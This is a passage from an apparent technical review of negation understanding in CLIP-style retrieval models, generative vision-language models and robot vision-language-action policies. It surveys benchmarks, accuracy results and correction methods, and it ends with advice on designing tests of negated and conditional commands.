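*SpaceVLM* also splits the caption first, but it then builds a new text vector. Let a be CLIP's vector for the affirmed part ("a kitchen") and b its vector for the denied part ("a toaster"). The method draws a circular region around each on the sphere where CLIP's vectors lie, made up of all vectors whose cosine with the centre is above a threshold, usually between 0.90 and 0.95. Pictures that fit the caption should lie inside the kitchen region and outside the toaster region. If θ is the angle between a and b, and φ is the angle whose cosine is the threshold, the middle of that area is

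d = [sin(φ + θ/2) a − sin(φ − θ/2) b] / sin θ

and the method ranks pictures by their cosine with d. For example, if a and b have a cosine of 0.8 and the threshold is 0.9, then d ≈ 1.16a − 0.21b.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that no single vector can represent negation, because d is a single vector. A small negative weight on the toaster helps a lot in ranking kitchens, though it may well be true that no vector cleanly separates cats from everything else. The method also worked on chest X-rays, where it raised BioMedCLIP's score on the negation test from 45.5% to 67.4%, about level with the affirmative control.

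*Seeing what's not there* (Aggarwal, More and colleagues, ICLR 2026) removes from the caption's vector q only the part that points along b, the denied object's vector, which leaves q − (q · b)b. Subtracting all of b doesn't work well, because CLIP's vectors for different concepts are entangled. After the removal, the method adds an "anchor" vector to bring the result back to where CLIP's caption vectors normally lie.

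Before the anchor is added, the new vector has a toaster component of zero, so, as Kim and colleagues point out, it ignores toasters but doesn't penalize pictures that contain them. Their method, Know-Thy-Not, adds a penalty when the picture appears to contain the denied object. They also built a search test, COCO-Confusion, in which every picture contains the affirmed object and some also contain the denied one. For "a car is present but no traffic light", the pictures show cars with and without traffic lights. On a scale where 100 means that all the right pictures come first, plain CLIP scored 63.2, subtraction 73.2 and Know-Thy-Not 82.8. Ordinary collections rarely contain such near misses, which helps explain why deletion alone did so well in NegBench's search task.

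The following figures show accuracy on the multiple-choice questions for OpenAI's CLIP and the LAION-trained version. They come from different research groups, so small differences mean little.

| Correction | OpenAI, COCO | OpenAI, VOC2007 | LAION, COCO | LAION, VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 38.7% | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| Subtraction | 72.5% | 78.6% | 70.0% | 75.5% |
| Region (SpaceVLM) | 66.3% | 81.1% | not reported | not reported |
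| Subtraction and penalty (Know-Thy-Not) | not reported | not reported | 79.5% | 92.1% |
| NAES, scoring each caption alone | 70.3% | 81.0% | 74.6% | 81.4% |
| NAES, comparing the options | 78.7% | 91.5% | 82.4% | 93.0% |

*Negation Matters* (Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) extended the region method by adding a push away from the denied object. In the comparison by Pokhrel and colleagues, this raised recall@5 on video search from 49.4% to 53.0% but made no real difference on COCO (55.1% without it, 54.9% with it).

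### How much the options give away

NAES performs best when it uses the objects mentioned in all four captions to score each one. This version replaces the fixed reference c with h, the average evidence for all those objects. An affirmed object contributes e − h to its caption and a denied object contributes h − e, and NAES averages these contributions over the objects in the caption.

In the earlier question about a photograph with a motorbike and no person, if the evidence is 0.30 for the motorbike and 0.20 for a person, h is 0.25, so "no person" scores 0.05 and "no motorbike" scores −0.05. This ranking depends only on the motorbike having more evidence than the person, not on whether 0.20 is low enough to mean that nobody is there. The comparison is easy on NegBench because the options usually name at least one object that is present and one that is absent. A person searching a photo library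 doesn't provide such a list. When NAES scores each caption alone, the LAION-trained CLIP loses about 8 points on COCO and 12 on VOC2007.

Pokhrel and colleagues made the questions harder by replacing a wrong option with one that says one visible object is present and another is absent, such as "a motorbike but no bus" for a picture with both. With OpenAI's CLIP, accuracy on COCO fell from 78.7% to 60.0%. Scoring each caption alone gave 60.2%, so comparing the options no longer helped. Adding two or four more wrong options lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points. Plain CLIP also lost 3 to 7 points with the added options, so part of that drop reflects a harder test.

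They also ran NAES without any image. It still answered half of the purely negated questions correctly, but almost none of the others. Apparently it chooses purely negated captions when it has no evidence, and a typical question of this kind offers two of them. The 84.5% on these questions is therefore best compared with a baseline of 50%, not the usual 25%. The improvement is still large and clearly depends on the image.

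### Denials that are not about objects

Detecting objects is not enough to tell whether a picture shows "a skier not looking at the camera", because the skier is there either way and the negation applies to what the skier is doing. It is also not enough for "a fruit not in a bowl", because a picture can contain both a fruit and a bowl with the fruit lying next to the bowl.

For such phrases, Pokhrel and colleagues tried a variant that compares two texts. For a silver refrigerator that is not open, the score is CLIP's match with "silver refrigerator" minus its match with "silver refrigerator that is open". They tested it on 440 descriptions, each of which fits one of two objects of the same kind. Plain CLIP chose correctly 58.0% of the time, and the variant 60.7% or 64.1%, depending on the version of NegSplit. Neither gain is statistically significant. On the 58 descriptions that negate a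 property or state, the first version scored 44.8%, below plain CLIP's 56.9%. "The apple that is not rotten" belongs to this group, so the big gains on NegBench are weak evidence of how well the method handles such a description.

Even for objects, weak evidence is ambiguous. A toaster may be absent, or it may be small, half hidden or hard for CLIP to recognise.

### Does a parser count as understanding?

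Apart from steering, the main corrections here depend on a parser, a separate program that finds the negation and works out what it applies to. CLIP then does not have to process the word "no". It measures how well a picture matches "a kitchen" and "a toaster", and a rule written by the researchers counts a match with "a toaster" against the caption, much as a search engine lets users exclude a word by typing a minus sign. The whole system handles "no toaster" correctly, which may be all that its users need, but it does not improve CLIP's compositional understanding. The result also indicates that, for common objects, CLIP's image vectors usually contain enough information to tell whether the object is there, so its very low scores on negated captions are mainly a failure of language.

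The parsing in these tests is also easy. On 60 COCO queries, NegSplit, a fixed list of negation words with a few rules, and human annotators' markings all produced identical search results. Aggarwal and colleagues report that their rules struggle with implicit negations and with sentences like "A large, decorative, but clearly not present, table", and they plan to use a small language model instead. *SpaceVLM* already uses one, trained on some of NegBench's own captions. A better parser would extend these methods to more kinds of sentence, but any mistake it makes about scope directly affects the score, because CLIP no longer sees the original wording.

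Steering is a better test of CLIP itself because CLIP has to identify which object the caption negates. With steering, CLIP's top result on short, simple queries is still wrong almost half the time. CLIP evidently detects negation in a caption, but there is much less evidence that it reliably connects the negation to the right words.

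## Negation in models that answer questions about images

Unlike a matching model, a generative VLM keeps each word of a question available while it processes the image. Given "Which fruit is not in the bowl?", its attention layers can connect "not" with "in the bowl" and both with particular parts of the picture. A generative VLM can also reason in steps, which a matching model cannot, by listing the fruit, checking which pieces are in the bowl and naming the rest. Its language model has usually learned from large amounts of ordinary text, where negation is much more common than in image captions. Despite these advantages, many generative VLMs have scored below chance on negated questions, as CLIP has on negated captions.

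### The NegVQA benchmark

In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to negate questions from 20 existing datasets of photographs, charts, documents and science problems. For example, "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" GPT-4o classified 7,379 of the 9,018 questions as negatable, but not ones such as "Find the value of x". Each negated question keeps the original right answer and one wrong answer but swaps their roles, so the name on the book's cover becomes the wrong answer. The researchers checked 100 of the negated questions by hand and found three errors.

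Each negated question is paired with the original affirmative question as a control, with the same picture and the same two options. The 20 models tested, from seven families, scored an average of 29.7 points lower on the negated versions. People answered 89% of a sample of 100 negated questions correctly, and most of their errors were on questions that needed specialist knowledge. The table shows four of the families. Its last column is an estimate, explained below, of how often the model took the negation into account.

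| Model | Original questions | Negated questions | Negations heeded (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.3% | 47.9% | 45% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.3% | 40.3% | 30% |
| Cambrian-8B | 83.8% | 55.7% | 58% |
| Cambrian-13B | 83.6% | 50.3% | 50% |
| Cambrian-34B | 87.4% | 59.9% | 63% |
| Molmo-1B | 80.7% | 32.2% | 21% |
| Molmo-7B-O | 81.3% | 38.6% | 32% |
| Molmo-72B | 87.5% | 74.5% | 83% |
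| Qwen2-VL-2B | 85.4% | 53.4% | 55% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.8% | 57.2% | 59% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.2% | 72.7% | 77% |

At least nine of the 20 models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Molmo-1B evidently identified the right author on most covers, but gave that name when asked who did not write the book.

### Why accuracy might fall before it rises

Zhang and colleagues also report a hint of a U-shaped curve, in which accuracy on negated questions falls as models grow and then recovers. They explain it by two abilities that develop at different rates. Let a be the model's accuracy on the original questions and n the share of negated questions in which it heeds the negation. If it answers the rest as though they were positive, its accuracy on the negated questions is

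n·a + (1 − n)(1 − a)

Let a be the fraction of the original yes/no questions that a model answers correctly, and n the fraction of negations it takes into account. A small model with a = 0.6 and n = 0.2 scores 44% on the negated questions. A medium-sized model with a = 0.85 and the same n scores 29%, because it more often gives the correct answer to the original question, which is wrong for the negated one. A large model with a = 0.92 and n = 0.8 scores 75%. Whenever n is below one half, increasing a lowers the score on negated questions.

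This could happen, but it doesn't fit the models that show the dip. Cambrian-13B did no better than Cambrian-8B on the original questions, so better question answering cannot explain why it lost 5 points on the negated ones. The last column of the table gives the formula's solution for n, the share of negations a model takes into account. This share falls from 58% to 50% for Cambrian and from 45% to 30% for LLaVA-1.5, so the larger models seem to have been worse at negation itself.

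The curve is also less regular than a U. Four of the seven families improved with every increase in size. LLaVA-1.5, tested at only two sizes, got worse at the larger one, and VILA improved, dipped at 13 billion parameters and improved again. The 13-billion versions of Cambrian and VILA also use an older language model, Vicuna, than the 8-billion versions, which use Llama 3. Two Molmo models of the same size but with different language models scored 38.6% and 55.3%. The choice of language model may therefore explain the dips better than size does.

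Text-only models have shown similar trends. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger language models could be less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and only instruction tuning reduced the problem. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists weak attention to "not" and too few negated training examples as possible causes, but leaves the question open.

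### A high score on simpler questions

"Who did not write this book?" is an unusual question to ask about a picture of a book. The right answer is a name that does not appear in the image, so a model has to understand the "not" and also reject the most visible option. More ordinary negated questions are easier for models.

In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 150 pairs of yes/no questions about negation, such as "In the image, is there no toaster to the left of a knife?" One of the researchers labelled the answers by looking at the photographs. The model got both questions in a pair right 88.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did equally well whether the negated object was present or absent. On NegVQA, the same model scored only 62.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

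A model's NegVQA score and its accuracy on the yes/no pairs can move in opposite directions. When Qi and Wang trained the model on its own apparent failures without checking the labels, its NegVQA score rose to 69.3%, but its accuracy on the pairs fell to 37.8%. NegVQA alone therefore cannot measure how well a model handles negation in general.

Their work also shows that a test can easily overstate a model's failures. They automatically generated millions of question pairs from existing image annotations, then checked 100 pairs on which the model's answers disagreed with the stored ones. The model was clearly wrong in only 45. The stored answer was wrong in 37, and the other 18 were ambiguous.

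### Prompts that explain the negation

If a model can see the relevant object but misreads the question, a better prompt might be enough. Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, tested this on NegVQA. Their method reduces a question to a template, or skeleton, so that "Which animal is not standing?" becomes "Which X is not Y?" It then shows the VLM three solved examples with the same template and has it write a one-sentence strategy. The method puts the template and strategy before the question and reuses them for later questions of the same form, without changing the model's weights.

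The researchers also had the models follow a fixed rule, which was to remove the negation word, answer the positive question and then choose the other option. A model that followed the rule perfectly would score as well on the negated questions as on the originals. The rule raised accuracy for both InternVL3 models but lowered it for both Qwen3-VL models, and Qwen3-VL-2B fell from 51.0% to 29.8%. A score that far below 50% suggests that the model often answered the positive question and then failed to switch to the other option.

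The template and strategy helped every model. The table shows accuracy on NegVQA and on DNVQA, a second test described below.

| Model | NegVQA, plain | NegVQA, with strategy | DNVQA, plain | DNVQA, with strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 61.2% | 67.8% | 57.6% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 51.0% | 54.4% | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 65.1% | 79.1% | 63.8% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.6% | 75.5% | 50.5% | 67.6% |
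| LLaVA-OneVision2-8B | 73.2% | 76.3% | 60.6% | 66.6% |

(The plain 70.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B is 8 points above Qi and Wang's figure for the same test, perhaps because the prompts differed.)

InternVL3-8B gained 14 points without any new visual ability, so at least that share of its errors came from how it handled the question. It is less clear what the strategy teaches. For questions of the form "What X is not Y", the generated sentence describes the right answer as "the option that specifies the incorrect attribute or action". NegVQA makes its right answers this way, by relabelling a wrong option as correct, so the sentence comes close to giving away how the test was built. The solved examples also closely resemble the test questions, because GPT-4o negated both sets and both draw on the dataset VQAv2. Such advice would probably help less with open questions, which have no options to reject.

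An ablation supports this reading for one model. With a randomly chosen template and strategy, InternVL3-8B still scored 76.1%, keeping 11 of the 14 points it had gained. Most of its improvement may therefore come from a general reminder that the question is negative. Qwen3-VL-8B gained only 0.4 points from a random pair, compared with 4.9 from the matching one, so its improvement did depend on the right kind of advice.

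### Negation without "not" or "no"

People often express exclusion without a negation word, as in "Which object is missing from the table?" Cai and colleagues built DNVQA to test models on such questions. They had a language model rewrite 1,000 ordinary questions using expressions such as "absent", "other than" and "different from", and discarded any rewrites that contained "not", "no", "never" or "without". The right answer is an option that was wrong for the original question, as in NegVQA.

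Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.5% on these questions with a plain prompt, no better than guessing, although it ranked second of the five models in the table on explicit negation. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so chance alone cannot explain the 20-point difference between its two scores. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on DNVQA without the template and strategy, and 64.2% with them.

These results suggest that some models rely on the word "not" as a signal to switch answers. They don't prove it, because the two tests use different questions and Cai and colleagues report no scores on the original, affirmative versions of the DNVQA items. A stricter test would use the same picture and ask the question with and without "not" ("Which object is not on the table?" and "Which object is missing from the table?"). *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* made a similar comparison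 with text-only models and found large differences in accuracy between a negative prefix such as "un-" and the word "not", even though the meaning was the same.

### Finding objects from negated descriptions

To point to "the dog that is not black", a model must apply the negation to a property and match the whole phrase to the right animal. This is closer to what a robot needs than choosing between two written answers. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) studied this task in *What "Not" to Detect* using detectors, which should draw a box around every object that fits a description and none if nothing fits.

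The negation part of the OVDEval benchmark pairs contradictory descriptions such as "black dog" and "dog that is not black". A detector can score well on average precision, the usual measure, even if it draws the same box for both. A stricter version of the measure removes boxes that overlap across the two descriptions.

| Model | Average precision | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 54.0 | 36.8 |
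| APE-Ti | 50.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.8 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.6 | 31.3 |

The specialised detectors Grounding DINO and APE-Ti combine the image with the individual words of the description but still show affirmation bias, so access to each word is not enough to prevent it.

The researchers take the generative model's lower scores as a sign that scale doesn't solve the problem. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses only 2 points under the stricter measure, whereas Grounding DINO loses 17. It seems to confuse opposite descriptions much less often, and its main weakness may be drawing accurate boxes. (A model that draws few boxes would also have few overlaps, so the comparison isn't conclusive.)

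Kang and colleagues improved Grounding DINO by fine-tuning it on negated descriptions and by merging the vectors of a negation and the word it modifies. For "not lying", the detector receives

(2·h₁ + h₂) / 3

where h₁ is the vector for "not" and h₂ the vector for "lying". The double weight stops the "not" from getting lost. Together, the two changes raised the stricter score from 36.8 to 47.6 and cut the false positive rate from 63.2% to 44.1%. In an ablation with less data, the fine-tuning alone cut false positives to 48.6% and merging the words made no further difference (48.5%), although it did add 2.7 points to the stricter score.

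### Aerial and satellite images

Disaster teams may need to know which roads are not flooded, and the objects they ask about can be tiny in an aerial image. In *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 22,464 items for such images and tested eight generative VLMs. Adding negation lowered accuracy on average by 8.6% on yes/no questions and 21.3% on scene classification. The accuracy of GeoChat, a model made for aerial images, fell by 63.7% on scene classification, probably because it had learned a fixed form of question. Two models trained to reason at length did no better than the others, which is some evidence that step-by-step reasoning is not enough.

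Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered 80% of negated yes/no questions about objects, 69% of those about attributes such as colour and 60% of those about states such as "flooded". Without scores on affirmative questions of each kind, it is hard to tell whether the negation or the property itself caused the difficulty.

Larger models were again not always more accurate. Versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 65%, 77%, 71% and 78% on the yes/no questions.

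Han and colleagues also adapted the models during testing, without labelled answers. Their method deletes the negation from a question and adjusts the model so that its answers to the two versions differ more, while keeping its answers to the version without the negation close to the original ones. With 150 unlabelled questions, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on the yes/no task from 75.0% to 79.5%. On a separate set of questions about real floods, an unmodified Qwen3-VL scored 95% on questions about whether something was present but 39% on counting, which is difficult even without a negation.

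### Can such models judge whether something is absent?

Sammani and colleagues used Qwen3-VL to judge CLIP's search results. Such models get about 30% or more of NegVQA wrong, but this judge never has to interpret a negated query. For a query that ends in "but no cashier", a separate language model writes two positive questions, one about the scene and one about whether a cashier is present. If an image matches the query, the judge should answer yes to the first and no to the second.

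Sammani and colleagues inferred that the judge was reliable because such models do well on harder tests. Qi and Wang's data support this more directly. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the three judges, answered both questions correctly in 95.9% of 147 pairs of questions about whether an object was present. Qi and Wang had excluded pairs that a person could not answer from the image, so accuracy on small or half-hidden objects is probably lower. Han and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.5 could misjudge absence in aerial images, and used a program that zooms in on parts of the image before deciding.

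As in NAES, a fixed rule then handles the negation. The approach is sound for simple absence in clear photographs, but it too depends on another model, here the one that writes the questions, to identify the scope of the negation correctly.

### The most recent models

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on negated questions. NegVQA's original results cover models released up to 2024. Cai and colleagues' tests cover GPT-4o and open models with up to 8 billion parameters, the newest from 2026.

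Evidence on newer commercial models is indirect. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 960 two-choice items from ten benchmarks, including 96 from NegBench. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% overall, while the matching models scored between 57% and 64%. People who saw the question first and could look for as long as they liked scored 81.0%. These scores are averages over ten benchmarks, so they are weak evidence about negation. The paper also found that the models' errors on the NegBench items did not resemble those of people under any viewing condition, and it suggests that language is a more likely cause of these errors than vision.

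*Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to describe what was missing from dangerous scenes, such as the guard on an angle grinder. Most of the models' answers were correct, but they included fewer than half of the missing objects on the reference list.

| Model | Named objects that were right | Listed objects that the model named |
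|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 37% |

Jiang and colleagues blame affirmation bias, but this task tests whether a model mentions an absence, not whether it understands "not". The reference list also partly reflects the choices of GPT-4o, which drafted it, and the people who corrected it. Even models fine-tuned on such lists named only about half of the objects.

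Qi and Wang came closer to a direct test when they used Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Seed2.1 Pro to check their labels. The three models answered each question, including the negated ones, without seeing the stored answer. By majority vote, they rejected 36 of the 37 wrong labels in the audited sample but also discarded a third of the genuine errors. Those figures combine negation with four other types of question, and the researchers had used the same sample to set up the procedure.

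An 8-billion-parameter model already gets 89% of simple yes/no pairs right, so the strongest models probably make few mistakes on questions like "Is there no toaster?" It is much less certain how they handle implicit negation, or sentences where "not" could apply to more than one thing.

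## Whether robot policies use their instructions

A robot policy can misinterpret "not" or "if" only when it uses its instruction. Generative VLMs can sometimes guess the answer to a question without using the image, and robot policies can similarly choose actions from the image without using the instruction. If each training scene is paired with only one task, the camera image is enough to identify the task, and a policy can learn the right movements without the words.

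Let a be the action, v the image and ℓ the instruction. By Bayes' rule,

p(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

The fraction measures how much the action adds to what the image already reveals about the instruction. If a scene with a jar always comes with "close the jar", both of its terms are close to 1, and

p(a | v, ℓ) ≈ p(a | v)

On such data, a policy that uses only the scene fits the demonstrations as well as one that follows instructions. If k tasks are equally likely in a scene, the instruction provides at most log₂ k bits of information about which task to do, which is about 3.3 bits for ten tasks and zero for one.

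### Policies that never see the words

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a policy can perform using vision alone, p(a | v). They trained one VLA normally and another with the instructions hidden, then compared them on 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark and on the four parts of LIBERO, the most widely used simulated benchmark for VLAs.

| Test | With instructions | Without instructions |
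|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Only the Goal tasks required the instructions. All ten share one scene, so a policy that guesses which task to do should succeed about 10% of the time, and the policy without instructions scored almost exactly that.

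This experiment shows that a policy could pass most of these tests without language, but not that ordinary policies do so. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions at test time from VLAs that had been trained with them. Averaged over LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time, π0.5 51.7% and its predecessor, π0, 18.5%. All three had scored above 94% with the instructions. An empty instruction is unlike anything in π0's training and may disrupt it, so its low score does not show that it understands language better.

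In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) also gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions and reported that its success fell significantly only on Long. Fang and colleagues measured 85.0% on Long and 10.0% on Goal, as expected if the scene alone determines the task in every suite except Goal.

The problem extends beyond LIBERO. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) audited five robot benchmarks for four weaknesses, including tasks that policies can solve by a shortcut. LIBERO and CALVIN, another popular benchmark, failed several of the checks.

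### New instructions in familiar scenes

Rewording an instruction is a poor test of whether a policy uses it, because a policy could keep succeeding either by understanding the new wording or by ignoring the text. Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions for ten policies, and success fell by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change. When they named a different target in the same scene (tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup), success fell almost to zero, and the arm often still reached for the original object.

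Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, drew a similar conclusion after a policy made nearly the same movement when its instruction was "xxx". They also reported that success collapsed when the task changed. But Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, point out a bug in the released code. For reworded and changed tasks, the policy received the original instruction while the simulator scored it on the new one. Even a policy that followed its instructions perfectly would have failed every changed task. If the nonsense instructions went through the same code, that test isn't evidence about whether the policy uses its instructions either.

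After fixing the bug, Chen and colleagues found that π0.5 still succeeded at least 90.8% of the time on every part of LIBERO when the instructions were reworded. On changed tasks, it scored 53.0% on Spatial, 11.0% on Object, 21.2% on Goal and 17.0% on Long. A scripted program given the same instructions and the location of everything in the scene completed 90 of 100 trials on the changed Object tasks, so those tasks were feasible. The original conclusion therefore still holds, but in a weaker form.

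*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) examined which part of an instruction a policy fails to follow. It kept LIBERO's table layouts and added 59 new tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

| What changed in the instruction | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 760 | 29.3% |
| Where to put it | 260 | 0% |
| The phrase that says which of two similar objects is meant | 100 | 11.0% |
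| The action, such as opening a drawer | 60 | 31.7% |

A policy that ignores language can average at most 1/k over all k tasks that share a scene. It should score near zero on the new tasks, because it would keep doing the trained one. π0.5's score of 21.4% on the new tasks therefore suggests that it makes some use of the instructions.

The zero for new destinations is harder to interpret because Hou and Zhao checked that each task was physically possible, but not that π0.5 already had the necessary movements. Training on 56 demonstrations of a single new task raised success on that task from 3.75% to 90%. Success would rise this way whether the policy had been ignoring the destination or had never learned to reach it.

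Fang and colleagues separated these explanations better with their own benchmark, LIBERO-CF, which also gives new instructions in old scenes. They recorded which object the gripper touched as well as whether the robot finished the task. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and the object from the trained task in 65.6%. It completed the requested task 13.2% of the time and the old, unrequested one 60.9% of the time. On one part of the benchmark, they then removed the old target from the table. Success on the same instructions rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so in many of the failed trials π0.5 had the necessary skill but was drawn to the familiar object. (Removing an object also makes the scene less cluttered, which might account for some of the gain.)

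### Words as cues for familiar movements

Changed instructions clearly affected what π0.5 did, but they often triggered a movement it had already learned instead of the one requested. Chen and colleagues classified its behavior in 381 trials with altered instructions or scenes. In 52% it did the original task, as a policy that ignored its instructions would. It did a different trained task in 15% and met or nearly met the new requirement in 27%. In one set of 30 trials that changed several parts of the instruction at once, it did a different trained task 21 times.

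*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which a robot must grasp one of two objects using movements familiar from training. GR00T-N1.6, a VLA from Nvidia, chose correctly 100% of the time when the instruction said "top" or "bottom". When the instruction named a colour and the objects had changed places, it chose correctly only 5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. "Red" had been paired with a downward movement in training, and the arm still moved down when the red object was at the top.

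Experiments on the policies' internals also show that the words of an instruction affect the predicted movement. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions for 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and measured the effect on π0.5 and a newer version of GR00T, N1.7. In activation patching, which resembles the transplants used on CLIP, researchers restore the original values at one layer and measure how the error in the predicted movement changes. Because this is slow, Wulff and Cangelosi mainly used attribution patching, which estimates the same effects from gradients, and checked some layers with activation patching.

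Both policies reacted strongly to reversed direction words ("left" for "right") and to an empty instruction, but weakly to synonyms, more general words and the names of objects that were not in the scene. In GR00T, replacing an object's name with that of an absent object had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym.

The estimates matched the actual patching closely for GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but not for π0.5 (0.09). For direction words in π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign, so the claim about where π0.5 processes them is weakly supported. The study also compares every prediction with the original demonstration, so if "left" becomes "right" and the arm correctly goes right, the error rises, just as it would if the change had only disrupted the arm's movement. The results therefore show that words influence the movement, but not that the policy interprets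 them correctly. None of the alterations involved negation.

### Two routes from words to movement

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, compared six VLAs by recording where the gripper first closed. When the instruction asked for a different object in a familiar scene, three of them, including OpenVLA-OFT, followed a scene shortcut and went to the place of the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 followed a word shortcut and went to where the newly requested object had been during training. The two shortcuts are easy to confuse because both lead to the requested object's old location when only that object has moved.

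In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movement by two routes. Information from the instruction can reach the action expert through the parts of the network that represent the image, or it can reach the action expert directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn, in 200 trials where the requested object had swapped places with another.

With nothing blocked, the arm reached the moved object in 29 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The same instruction therefore directed the arm towards the object's current position through the image and towards its training position through the direct route. When the object was in its usual place, blocking the direct route made almost no difference (the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 trials), so ordinary tests don't reveal the conflict.

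This explains why simply making a policy pay more attention to its instruction may not help. Fang and colleagues proposed a correction of that kind, which exaggerates the difference between the movements predicted with and without the text. Zhang and colleagues instead treated the routes separately. If v is the direction that the action expert predicts, g the part due to the image route and d the part due to the direct route, they used

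v + 5g − d

On LIBERO's Object tasks with swapped positions, this raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while the correction for the whole instruction left it at 16.4%.

The explanation doesn't cover every policy. In π0, blocking either route produced no reaches to the moved object, and attention to the object's name did not follow the object to its new place. π0 seems to have lost the ability to locate the named object, whereas π0.5 could still locate it but often failed to act on that information. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports the second problem more widely. Its internal analyses could recover the requested target after the instruction changed, but the policies often failed to switch to that target.

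Zhang and colleagues used only affirmative commands. But a policy that moves to the milk's usual place when a command contains the word "milk" would presumably also go there when the command is "anything but the milk".

### Commands that name absent objects

A policy that goes to an object's usual place may not check whether the object is there. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the table, the arm grasped at the empty spot. To follow a conditional instruction such as "if there is a jar, close it", a robot also has to notice when there is no jar.

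Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, trained a policy to reject commands it could not carry out. They took demonstrations of nine simulated tasks and added examples with two kinds of false commands. Some named a plausible object from another task, such as a safe when the scene held only a jar, and the robot had to say that there was no safe and ask whether the user meant the jar. Others were absurd, such as "open the top elephant", and the robot had to say so and stop.

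The trained policy detected all the plausible false commands and an average of 95.6% of the absurd ones across the nine tasks (the text gives 97.78%). The policy it was based on detected none, which is unsurprising because it had been trained only to act. Learning to refuse did not noticeably reduce success on valid commands, which was 42.67% for the trained policy and 38.67% for the original, a difference well within the margin of error.

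These scores may overstate how carefully the policy checks the scene. Each scene was still paired with one valid task, so the policy could reject "close the safe" in a jar scene without looking for a safe, because jar scenes never come with that command. It might then reject a valid but unfamiliar request. A stricter test would give the same command in two versions of a scene, one with the safe and one without. The researchers also don't report how often the policy refused valid commands.

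### What a test of negation or conditions must control

A test first needs a scene in which several commands make sense and each calls for a different action. Suppose a spoon and a knife are on the table, and in training the robot always handed over the spoon in this scene. Four commands distinguish the main possibilities.

| Command | Always does the scene's usual task | Goes for the named tool | Understands the command |
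|---|---|---|---|
| "Hand me the spoon" | Right | Right | Right |
| "Hand me the knife" | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "Hand me a tool, except the knife" | Right | Wrong | Right |
| "Hand me a tool, except the spoon" | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

A robot that never uses its instructions would get a perfect score on a test with only the third command. The affirmative commands show whether the words affect the robot's choice, and a run with no instruction shows how much the scene affects it.

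The objects also have to change places between trials, including to places they did not occupy in training. Otherwise a robot can pass the affirmative commands by remembering where the spoon was before, and the negation test would then measure a policy that cannot find the objects named in its commands. The first object the gripper touches should be recorded separately from success, so that dropping the spoon is not mistaken for misunderstanding the command. *RoboFollow* (2026), a benchmark built around scenes that cannot be solved without language, scores intention and execution separately in this way.

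A test of whether a policy uses the condition in a command needs reversed commands as well as cases where the condition is true and cases where it is false. Given "if the cup is dirty, put it in the sink, otherwise put it on the shelf", a policy that has learned to put dirty cups in the sink and clean ones on the shelf will pass in both cases without using the condition. It will fail in both cases if the command is reversed to "if the cup is clean, put it in the sink, otherwise put it on the shelf".

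The bug in LIBERO-PRO shows that researchers should record the text that reaches the policy. A scripted program that reads the same text can confirm that the commands arrive and that the tasks are possible, as Chen and colleagues' program did.

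## Negated commands to robots

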